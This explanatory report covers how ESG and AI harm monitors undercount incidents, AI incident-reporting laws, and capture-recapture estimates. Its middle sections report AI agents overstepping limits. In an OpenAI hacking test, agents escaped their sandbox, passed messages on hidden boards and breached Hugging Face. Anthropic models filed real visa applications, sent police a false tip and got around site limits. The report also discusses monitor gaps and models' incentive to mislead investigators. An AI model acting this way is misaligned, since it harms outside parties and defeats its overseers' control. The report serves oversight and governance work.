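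Companies can influence environmental, social and governance (ESG) data by publishing flattering information, discouraging criticism or pressuring the rating provider. Greenwashing, which gives a misleading impression of environmental performance, mainly relies on flattering information. *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (2026) cites a study in which companies with better ESG ratings had more reported cases of greenwashing. Publicity may have raised the ratings, but the highly rated companies may also have been larger and attracted more scrutiny.

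Controversy data catch greenwashing only when somebody exposes it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that detection based on scandals misses the more sophisticated cases, which stay within the law and never come to light. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) add in *Measuring climate credibility?* that RepRisk's greenwashing incidents depend on media coverage and the provider's own classification, and are not legal findings. A company with no recorded greenwashing may be honest, or it may greenwash skilfully enough to avoid exposure.

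Good publicity shouldn't directly lower a company's RepRisk score, because RepRisk ignores what companies publish about themselves and counts only negative incidents. Publicity can help more at LSEG, which averages a low controversy score with a general ESG score based mostly on what the company discloses. If better disclosure raises the general score by ten points, the combined score rises by five, even if the company has done nothing about the controversy.

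Companies also try to repair their reputations after a scandal. Vasilescu and Wisniewski (2026), in *Using charitable donations to rebuild corporate reputation following controversies*, found that companies appear to give more to charity after a controversy. Testing whether this improves controversy scores would require a comparison group, because a RepRisk score falls to zero in about 20 months if nothing else happens, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that drop to the donations.

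Favourable publicity can also hurt a company. A study summarised by Gies College of Business (2026) defined greenwashing as receiving more favourable climate coverage than a company's performance merits. Companies with more greenwashing suffered a sharper negative financial reaction when the media paid attention to climate change.

A lawsuit against a critic could keep an allegation out of the news. A local newspaper that can't afford to defend itself may drop a true story, and a screening company would then have nothing to find. The effect on scores is very hard to measure because a researcher would need to know which stories newspapers dropped. Counting lawsuits is not enough, since some newspapers give in after a lawyer's letter, before any lawsuit is filed, and some lawsuits are justified.

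The clearest measured effect of outside pressure on controversy ratings comes from a dispute about companies operating in Israel. *Chicago Financial Firm Removes Over 100 Negative ESG Ratings* (Pierre, 2023) reports that Morningstar, which owns the rating provider Sustainalytics, removed 109 negative controversy ratings. Jewish organisations had complained for years that the ratings were biased. According to Jewish Currents (2023), Jewish federations also lobbied officials in Illinois and other states to put Morningstar on "do not invest" lists.

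Observers disagree about whether this corrected the record or suppressed part of it. A law firm's outside review found no "pervasive or systemic bias", according to White & Case's *Facing heat over ESG ratings, Morningstar tapped this lawyer*, although it did find a problem with one product. FDD (2022), a think tank critical of the ratings, objected to their sources, which it considered anti-Israel. Morningstar later hired independent experts, who advised that even credible sources don't guarantee credible information. But the head of a human rights group, quoted in The Forward, called a new rule excluding some territorial disputes "mystifying" and argued that investors need more data.

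To settle the question, someone would have to reassess the 109 cases from the original evidence. Either way, the ratings changed because the provider changed its assessment of the companies, and their conduct may have stayed the same. An investor who saw only the new ratings could mistake the change for an improvement in the companies' conduct.

### False reports of AI harm

For AI, the best-documented manipulation concerns what chatbots and news sites publish, not the incident databases. The AI Incident Database lists the Pravda network as an AI incident because the network appears designed to influence chatbots' answers. OpenAI's reports on influence operations give other examples, including an Iranian campaign whose invented journalists show that a planted story can get past an editor.

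Someone could file a deliberately false report with an AI incident database. This doesn't appear to be documented, though a good fake would be hard to discover. The database accepts alleged harms, so an exaggerated accusation can meet its rules. Outsiders often can't check the accusation, because only the user and the company have the conversation. A screenshot proves little, since anyone can edit one or leave out the messages that led to the answer.

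Another plausible problem is that AI-written posts could distort counts of harms, most easily the rare ones, which can also be the most serious. In the Reddit study, the category for severe mental health crises and self-harm had only about 300 posts a month. Adding 300 fake posts a month would double that count but would raise the largest category, user frustration, by only about 2%.

A post written with AI isn't necessarily false. Someone with a real grievance may use a chatbot because they write poorly in English, and a filter that removed all AI-written posts would remove theirs too.

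It is easier to show that companies disclose selectively than to show why. Companies rarely mention specific known AI incidents in their investor filings, but most of those incidents may not have mattered enough to investors to include. Anthropic selects notable and novel cases for its misuse report, which is a reasonable way to make the report interesting but also lets the company choose which failures outsiders hear about.

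Rivals, campaigners and the companies involved can all influence the number of harms counted without lying. Some accusations come from competitors, such as Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies copied its models. A campaigner might want to count each of Grok's sexualised images as a separate harm, while xAI would presumably prefer one entry for all of them. A company might also call a chatbot's mistake a "technical issue" so that searches for AI-related terms miss it. Loaded words can also change how an event is labelled, as the conflict experiments in Nigeria showed. Classifying a neutrally worded version of the same report would show whether the label depends on the wording, but the rewrite could lose important information, because a word such as "unprovoked" is sometimes accurate.

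### What the defences cost

A monitor could accept only established sources. This would keep out most fake sites, but it would also exclude many small local newspapers, and established outlets make mistakes too, as the Pravda links show. In *Global Realignments*, Gardner and Bell recommend assessing GDELT's sources for quality and state ownership. Labelling sources is better than deleting them because researchers can then check whether leaving out state media changes a result.

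Requiring two independent sources is a stronger test, but it misses the largest share of real attacks where there are few outlets. Suppose that each outlet has a 30% chance of reporting an attack, independently of the others.

| Outlets in the area | Attacks with at least one report | Attacks with at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 85% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |

The rule removes about an eighth of the recorded attacks in the first area and more than four fifths in the second. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent objects on the same grounds to the UN's count of about 13,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine. The UN requires two independent sources for each death, which the article calls impossible to obtain in Russian-occupied territory. The UN acknowledges that the true toll is far higher.

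ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023) describes a more flexible rule. ACLED's researchers look for confirmation when an armed group claims a large or unusual attack, because other sources should have noticed it. They may accept the group's reports of small clashes in remote areas, where the group can be the only regular source. They also judge reliability by region, and have used Telegram reports about Islamic State from Iraq but not from Burkina Faso. This approach keeps many real events that a two-source rule would lose, but it could also let through a small invented clash.

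The best defence against flooding is to trace each report's provenance, or where it came from. If a monitor can link twenty Pravda articles to one Telegram post, it can count them as one source. *Happenstance* (2022) used a related method, matching text by meaning to trace Russian state-media narratives on Reddit. But similar texts don't prove copying, since two people can describe the same real event. Publishing full provenance can also endanger sources. Some of ACLED's partners in Syria, Burundi and Somalia stay anonymous for their safety.

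Checking GDELT's 63 million records a year by hand, at one minute each, would take about a million hours, or the work of more than 600 full-time staff. Checking only the records that would change a published conclusion would take much less time. For example, an analyst who sees a sudden rise in kidnappings could read the articles behind it before publishing a chart. This won't catch reports that someone has suppressed, and the people checking may share the biases of the sources they trust.

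People who misuse AI models adapt to companies' monitoring, so companies have good reason to keep their detection thresholds secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and a company could quietly raise its threshold and report a fall in misuse. Without revealing the threshold, companies could let outsiders see such changes by publishing the date of each one and how much it changed the number of flags on a fixed set of old conversations.

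## AI deployments that leave no public trace, and the duty to report

A harm can go unreported even if nobody hides it. Some uses of AI lead to no news story and no conversation that a provider checks, although somebody usually has some record of those uses.

| Use or harm | What trace remains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run privately | Download counts, server rental records, damage to the victim's systems | Hosting sites, cloud providers, victims |
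| Traffic a provider has agreed not to store | Bills, usage totals, perhaps classifier scores | The provider (the customer may keep the text) |
| AI agents used inside AI companies | Transcripts and security alerts | The company |
| Gradual harms spread over many people | Health, school and labour statistics, usage data | Public agencies and AI companies |

### Models on other people's machines

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the hosting site can count the download, but only the person running the model has the conversations. Much of this private use is legitimate. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*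 (2026) explains that the staff then used an open-weight model on the company's own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

Attackers can have the same privacy. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which open models running locally powered a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A victim of such a worm might have a detailed log of the attack and still not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model.

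Nobody knows how many agents people run privately, but the tools for them are plentiful. The UK AI Security Institute studied 177,000 agent tools. Matias and Zhang, who cite the study, write that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many agents supported finance and business operations. These figures describe what the agents can do, but they don't measure how often people run them or whether they have hurt anyone. A tool downloaded once may never be opened, or a company may use it every day.

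People without powerful hardware can rent it from a cloud provider. The provider knows who pays, when the machines run and which addresses they contact. It usually doesn't read what its customers' programs write, so it would struggle to distinguish a model writing scam messages from one writing a shop's newsletter. It could notice unusual traffic from an attack, but that traffic may point to the wrong person. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relayed some of their activity through a program that an unrelated customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Modal itself was not compromised, and its customer records would have led an investigator to that customer first.

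Cloud providers are better placed to help trace an attack that a victim has reported than to discover misuse on their own. They would catch more if they inspected their customers' activity more closely, but that would mean reading the data of hospitals, banks and everyone else who rents a server. It would still miss anyone who owns the necessary hardware.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

Some businesses use a commercial model only if the provider agrees not to store their data, as Anthropic promised eligible customers for two of its Fable models. The provider can still run a classifier on each message as it arrives, and could keep the classifier's score after deleting the text. But when someone discovers a new kind of harm, the provider can't check old conversations for it.

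A provider that deletes such a customer's transcripts loses the ability to search them later for incidents. Anthropic had kept its own test transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company searched them for cases in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

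A customer may hold the only remaining copy of the text from its traffic, and could use it to investigate an accident or delete it to hide misuse.

### Harms too small to notice one at a time

Gradual harms can produce plenty of data without a single recognisable case. If heavy use of a chatbot raised the share of people who develop depression in a year from 5% to 5.1%, there would be 10,000 extra cases among 10 million heavy users. Another 500,000 would have become depressed anyway, and no doctor could tell which patients belonged to which group.

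Finding the effect would require a very large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two equally large groups with an average rate $p$, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Here $p$ is about 0.05 and $d$ is 0.001, so $n$ is about 750,000. Even a study of that size could mislead, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. Health services hold the diagnoses and AI companies hold the usage data, so researchers would also have to link the two without exposing patients.

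### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

AI companies have far better records of their own agents, but outsiders rarely see those records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test.

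OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the message board was |
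| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the attacker and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
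| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and investigated |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence and connected their investigations |

The agents had reached the internet again on 8 July and breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By then, Hugging Face had reported the unknown attacker to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

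The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, the software raised a warning and people decided that it didn't justify stronger action. The decision is easier to understand here because this was a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to do some of the things that security tools flag. But responders had also found the message board, and agents in separate tests were not supposed to exchange information.

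OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap: the company already used programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mostly on internal coding work rather than research tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar failure, because OpenAI now knows what this one looks like. An outside test has also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

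Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The procedure would probably have stopped the test in June if the alert had counted as serious enough. It will also interrupt harmless research, and staff who have to restart their work every week may push for a higher threshold.

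### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's agents caused much less damage, but the company took longer to notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May 2026 and 19 in August.

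*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered such incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that its systems had never been compromised. Both the department and Anthropic had held evidence of the incidents for weeks or months. The department had little reason to suspect anything, because an incomplete application from an AI agent can look like one from a careless traveller, but Anthropic had the means to connect the applications to its test.

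Another model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September too, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these and similar cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but leaving out the names makes the company's assessment harder to check.

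Better detection of escape attempts may not catch this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. But a model that is allowed to use the web can submit a form without breaking out, and the action is harmful only because the form is real. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. This prevents the mistake during those tests, but customers' agents still need the live web for many ordinary tasks.

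### What the law requires

Companies have disclosed many of these incidents voluntarily. Several laws also require reports, but they differ in who must report and how much harm must have occurred.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Generally 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Duties for the main list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 |
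| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm | Already applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Already applies |
| White House demand of October 2026 | All AI companies | Immediately | Penalties unclear |

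Article 72 of the EU AI Act supports the reporting duty in Article 73 by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. Without this monitoring, a provider might never learn of an incident it has to report. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses. Companies that use high-risk systems will also have to tell the provider about serious incidents before they inform the authorities.

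The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The code of practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, sets out more detailed commitments for meeting that article's reporting duty.

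New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to file reports and establishes an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal process is newer and less settled. On 9 October, leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

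The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker deliberately made the agent misbehave. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and investigate the root cause before restarting a system. Hoefer notes that the visa applications look much like a control incident, although no conventional hack took place.

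### Below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The likely reason is the law's emphasis on physical harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, summarises the threshold as unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to injuries or damages. The statute's wording is narrower for loss of control, requiring "death or bodily injury". The agents stole credentials and copied private code but didn't physically injure anyone.

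GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The most likely reason is the code of practice, which requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Hennis also thinks the break-in fits the framework of the AI Act. But OpenAI may have notified the authorities as a precaution, without believing it had a legal duty to do so.

The EU's threshold excludes other warning signs. OpenAI's agents had also used several public websites as message boards, including an abandoned German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September after a Reuters report, and its officials had reportedly known for weeks. The messages were public, but someone had to recognise that AI agents had written them. Hennis argues that the wiki incident wasn't a serious incident under the AI Act because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the damage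 to property was slight.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. That change would cover the break-in but might not cover the visa applications, because the model used a public form.

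### Should companies report near misses?

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to identify which agent did what, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, regulators would check that they did, and the whole industry would learn from the failures.

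The break-in supports several of these proposals. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker, and OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, which would have been a reportable near miss. But a report might not have prevented the breach, because California's 15-day deadline would have made it due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. To prevent harm, a regulator would need much faster reports and staff able to act on them. Slower reports can still help other companies avoid the same failure.

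Independent investigations also need time and access. Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the break-in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has since called for investigations into whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months, although a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

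One objection is cost. OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that smaller competitors may find such costs harder to absorb, so stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead. Most of this burden comes from security and monitoring, and writing a report is cheap by comparison. A regulator could ask small developers to report known incidents without requiring them to have the same monitoring systems.

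Confidentiality is a harder problem. Hoefer explains that a candid report may reveal which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. This information is useful for preventing the next incident, but also for suing the company. GovAI proposes pilot "safe harbours" to encourage early and honest reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS, would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme.

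If a safe harbour only stopped plaintiffs from using the report in court, victims could still sue based on other evidence. If it protected the company from claims about the incident itself, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly. The narrower version seems much easier to justify, though companies may report less under it.

Reporting near misses could also overwhelm the regulator. If a company searched 481 million transcripts with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would get about 4,800 false alarms. A company that feared penalties for failing to report might send them all without checking, and the regulator's staff would then develop alert fatigue. Regulators could limit this by requiring immediate reports only when an agent affects an outside system or defeats an important control, and periodic totals for lesser events. Companies would still disagree about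 what counts as important, so their totals would be hard to compare.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and examines how mandatory reporting thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. It defines incidents to include near misses. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat California's approach to sorting incoming reports as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

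### Beyond the largest developers

Even a perfect system covering the largest developers would miss many agents and open-weight models. Matias and Zhang, writing for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, criticise New York's law for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them. A cheap model that can move money or control a computer may be riskier than an expensive one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

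They also want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a system, not just its maker. If a clinic used an open-weight model to answer patients' questions, the clinic would report dangerous answers. This would reveal some of the accidents that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can't detect. It would also require thousands of organisations with no AI specialists to report. The clinic would have to protect its patients' privacy while giving investigators enough detail to be useful.

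Matias and Zhang also worry that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An investigator therefore can't rely on an agent's own explanation and needs independent logs of its actions. Human investigators may have conflicts of interest too, so Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising those conflicts.

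A wider duty to report would help much more with accidents than with deliberate misuse. The clinic might report a dangerous answer if its staff noticed one, but a fraudster using the same model would not report the fraud. Evidence would have to come from someone else, such as the victim or a bank that noticed the payments, and they might not know the fraudster had used AI.

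## Estimating how much a monitor misses

A bank's fraud files and a news-based monitor would each miss many AI scams, but the number of scams that appear in both can help estimate how many appear in neither. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, then catch another batch and see how many have tags. Statisticians call this capture-recapture. *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, traces it to John Graunt's work on mortality in the 1600s.

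Suppose database A has 400 incidents, database B has 150, and 60 appear in both. A therefore contains 40% of B's incidents. If B's incidents are typical, A also contains 40% of all incidents, so there must be about 1,000:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 150}{60} = 1{,}000$$

A and B together have 490 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 510 in neither. The 95% range for the total, accounting only for chance, is roughly 820 to 1,170. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that the formula is biased for small samples and cites a well-known correction, the Chapman estimator. Here it would lower the estimated total from 1,000 to 992.

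### When the overlap misleads

Slides from the National Academies list the basic assumptions. The total must not change between the two counts, every case must have the same chance of being found, and the lists must be independent. AI incident databases probably violate the last two.

If A and B rely on the same newspapers, they might share 100 incidents instead of 60. The estimate then falls to 600, with only 150 missing from both. If the real total is still 1,000, the true number missing is 550. The estimate can also be too high. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) notes that they include a concentrated collection of reporting from Kosovo. If the OECD's monitor has few of those cases, they lower the share of AIID incidents that appear in both databases, which raises the estimate.

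When some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others, the estimate is distorted even if the databases work independently. In a hypothetical example, each database records 80% of famous incidents and 10% of obscure ones.

| | Real total | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 200 |
| Obscure | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 240 | 240 | 136 | 424 |

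Separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents add up to the right total, but a single estimate for all incidents is less than half that number. In practice, researchers can separate incidents by severity, country or language, but not by every characteristic that affects reporting.

No such adjustment accounts for events that had no chance of reaching either list. If there were another 500 incidents like that of the infant with untreated tuberculosis, whose parents never suspected the chatbot, every number in the table's last four columns would stay the same.

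Missed matches also inflate the estimate. In the first example, if researchers fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. *Whose Risks Count?*, which merged three AI incident databases, told its language model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for building a list, but any matches it misses would make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

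### Deaths at sea

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025. They sorted each incident's sources into four groups: international organisations, governments, humanitarian groups and the media. Their model assumes several hidden types of incident, each with its own chance of reaching each group. This allows for unequal chances and for sources that copy each other.

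| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% range) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,200–2,591 | 60–71% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 30,426–39,172 | 66–85% |

Small incidents were the most likely to go unrecorded. Overall reporting rates looked fairly stable over time, but Zens and Sigman suspect that surveillance of large incidents improved while the average incident became smaller and harder to notice, so the two changes offset each other.

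The main weakness is that one team compiled all the records. If that team learned of a shipwreck from the UN and didn't note a newspaper report of it, the overlap between sources looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. AI incident databases have the same problem, because their editors may stop looking for sources once they have enough for an entry.

### The same news agencies, very different totals

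Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed capture-recapture for conflict events, according to the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News*. The method is easy to try on counts from *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias*, by Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues. For Africa, they used Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports to count the months with state repression in each country in 2012 and 2013. For Colombia, they used reports from Reuters and the Spanish agency EFE to count the years from 2000 to 2009 in which armed groups attacked civilians in each municipality. The last column is calculated from their counts and does not appear in the study.

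| Database | First agency | Second agency | Both | Either | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, SCAD (human-coded) | 44 | 76 | 21 | 99 | 159 |
| Africa, ICEWS (automated) | 149 | 325 | 106 | 368 | 457 |
| Colombia, UCDP (human-coded) | 81 | 161 | 18 | 224 | 725 |
| Colombia, ICEWS (automated) | 117 | 228 | 37 | 308 | 721 |

Based on the SCAD data alone, an estimated 60 or so African country-months of repression were missing. ICEWS recorded 368 country-months from the same two agencies, more than twice SCAD's estimated total. ICEWS uses somewhat broader categories and probably contains more false records, so the true number could be between the two totals.

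The close agreement between the two Colombian estimates shouldn't be reassuring. Bagozzi and colleagues also compared the records with a detailed archive kept by CINEP, a Colombian research centre, and found that for each agency, most of the cases in ICEWS had no match in the archive. False records inflate the estimate because two sources seldom make the same mistake, so these records lengthen the lists but rarely add to the overlap. In the first invented example, if 100 of A's 400 incidents were false and none of those were in B, the correct estimate would be 750 instead of 1,000.

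### Models that correct for missed reports

Cook and colleagues (2017) developed a related model for researchers who want to know what causes events as well as how many there were. For each place and month, $F$ is the probability that an event happened, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the probabilities that each source missed it. Then

$$P(\text{neither source reports an event}) = (1-F) + \alpha_1\alpha_2F$$

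A month with no reports may therefore have been peaceful, or both sources may have missed an event. The model estimates $F$ from characteristics such as a country's wealth, population and level of democracy. It can also let the miss rates vary, for example with how many stories an agency publishes about the country. The model assumes that, given these factors, the sources miss events independently of each other, and that they never report events that didn't happen.

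Bagozzi and colleagues tested the model on simulated data in which the true effect of one cause was 1. The ordinary model in the table uses the combined reports without correcting them.

| Events missed by the two sources | Ordinary model: 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Cook and colleagues' model: the same | Standard deviation of its estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 20% | 86% | 96% | 0.08 |
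| 10% and 90% | 82% | 94% | 0.09 |
| 85% and 90% | 0% | 94% | 0.51 |

The correction works well if at least one source is good. If both are bad, its stated uncertainty is still accurate, but the estimates are too imprecise to be much use. Both sources may well be bad for news-based AI monitors.

The results from the real African data depended heavily on the assumptions about reporting. When the model used fixed miss rates, the ICEWS data suggested that richer countries had more months of repression. They suggested fewer months once the miss rates could vary with wealth and news attention.

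Bagozzi and colleagues also found that the corrected predictions from SCAD and ICEWS correlated almost equally well with independent human rights scores. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because the predictions are based on wealth, population and democracy, which would probably correlate with human rights scores anyway.

### Reading what the monitor passed as safe

An AI company with full logs doesn't need a second list. It can draw a random sample of the conversations that its classifier didn't flag and have people read them. If the true rate of harmful conversations is $p$, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is about $e^{-pn}$. That chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so a sample with no cases gives

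$$\text{95\% upper bound on the rate} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes reading about 300,000 conversations, or 15,000 hours of work at three minutes each. The invented chatbot company has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its monitor catches 950 of those. A sample of 300,000 with no missed harmful conversations would show only that the monitor misses fewer than about 1,000 a day, so its recall could still be as low as 49%. Small checks are much less informative. In the Reddit study, one missed post among 50 left a range for recall of 42% to 99%.

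The company can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects to find misses. Suppose that 40 of the 50 missed conversations are among the million that scored just below the threshold. Reading 100,000 of that million should turn up about four, each representing ten misses. The other ten are among the 99 million conversations scored as clearly harmless, and reviewers would almost certainly never find them. Harmful conversations in a language the classifier can't interpret might also end up in this group.

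Sampling each language separately helps estimate harm in rarely used languages. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is in Hausa, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 30 Hausa conversations, and finding no harm in them rules out only rates above about 10%. Finding none in a separate sample of 3,000 Hausa conversations would lower that limit to about 0.1%. To estimate the overall rate, the company would weight each language by its share of use. The company would need reviewers who speak Hausa and a program that reliably recognises the language.

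Researchers could check a news monitor in a similar way. They would choose newspapers at random in a country, including small local ones, and have native speakers read every issue from randomly chosen weeks. For each AI harm that the readers found and the monitor missed, the researchers would trace the step at which the monitor missed it. This would measure recall only for published harms, but it would separate gaps in the sources from errors in classification.

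### Planting cases with known answers

Because real cases are rare, a company can test its monitor by planting fake harmful conversations in its traffic. If it plants 200 and the monitor flags 190, the monitor's recall on those cases is 95%, with a confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. The test can include human reviewers, as long as they don't know which conversations are fake and someone removes the fakes before they reach the published counts or the police.

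The drawback is that people can plant only harms they have thought of. Few test writers would have imagined the bromide poisoning before it happened. Invented conversations may also be easier to recognise than real ones. The safest way to test a news monitor is to run old articles about known incidents through a private copy of it, since publishing fake news as a test would be irresponsible.

Real incidents sometimes provide a similar test by accident. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI agents, reports that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. With only four incidents, recall could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same paper reports that Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by copying the attacker's decoding method. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported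 cases, so even a perfect classifier would have missed anything in the other 80%.

### Has anyone tried this on AI incidents?

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for an AI incident database, and no AI company appears to have published its monitor's recall as measured by random checks or planted cases in live traffic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

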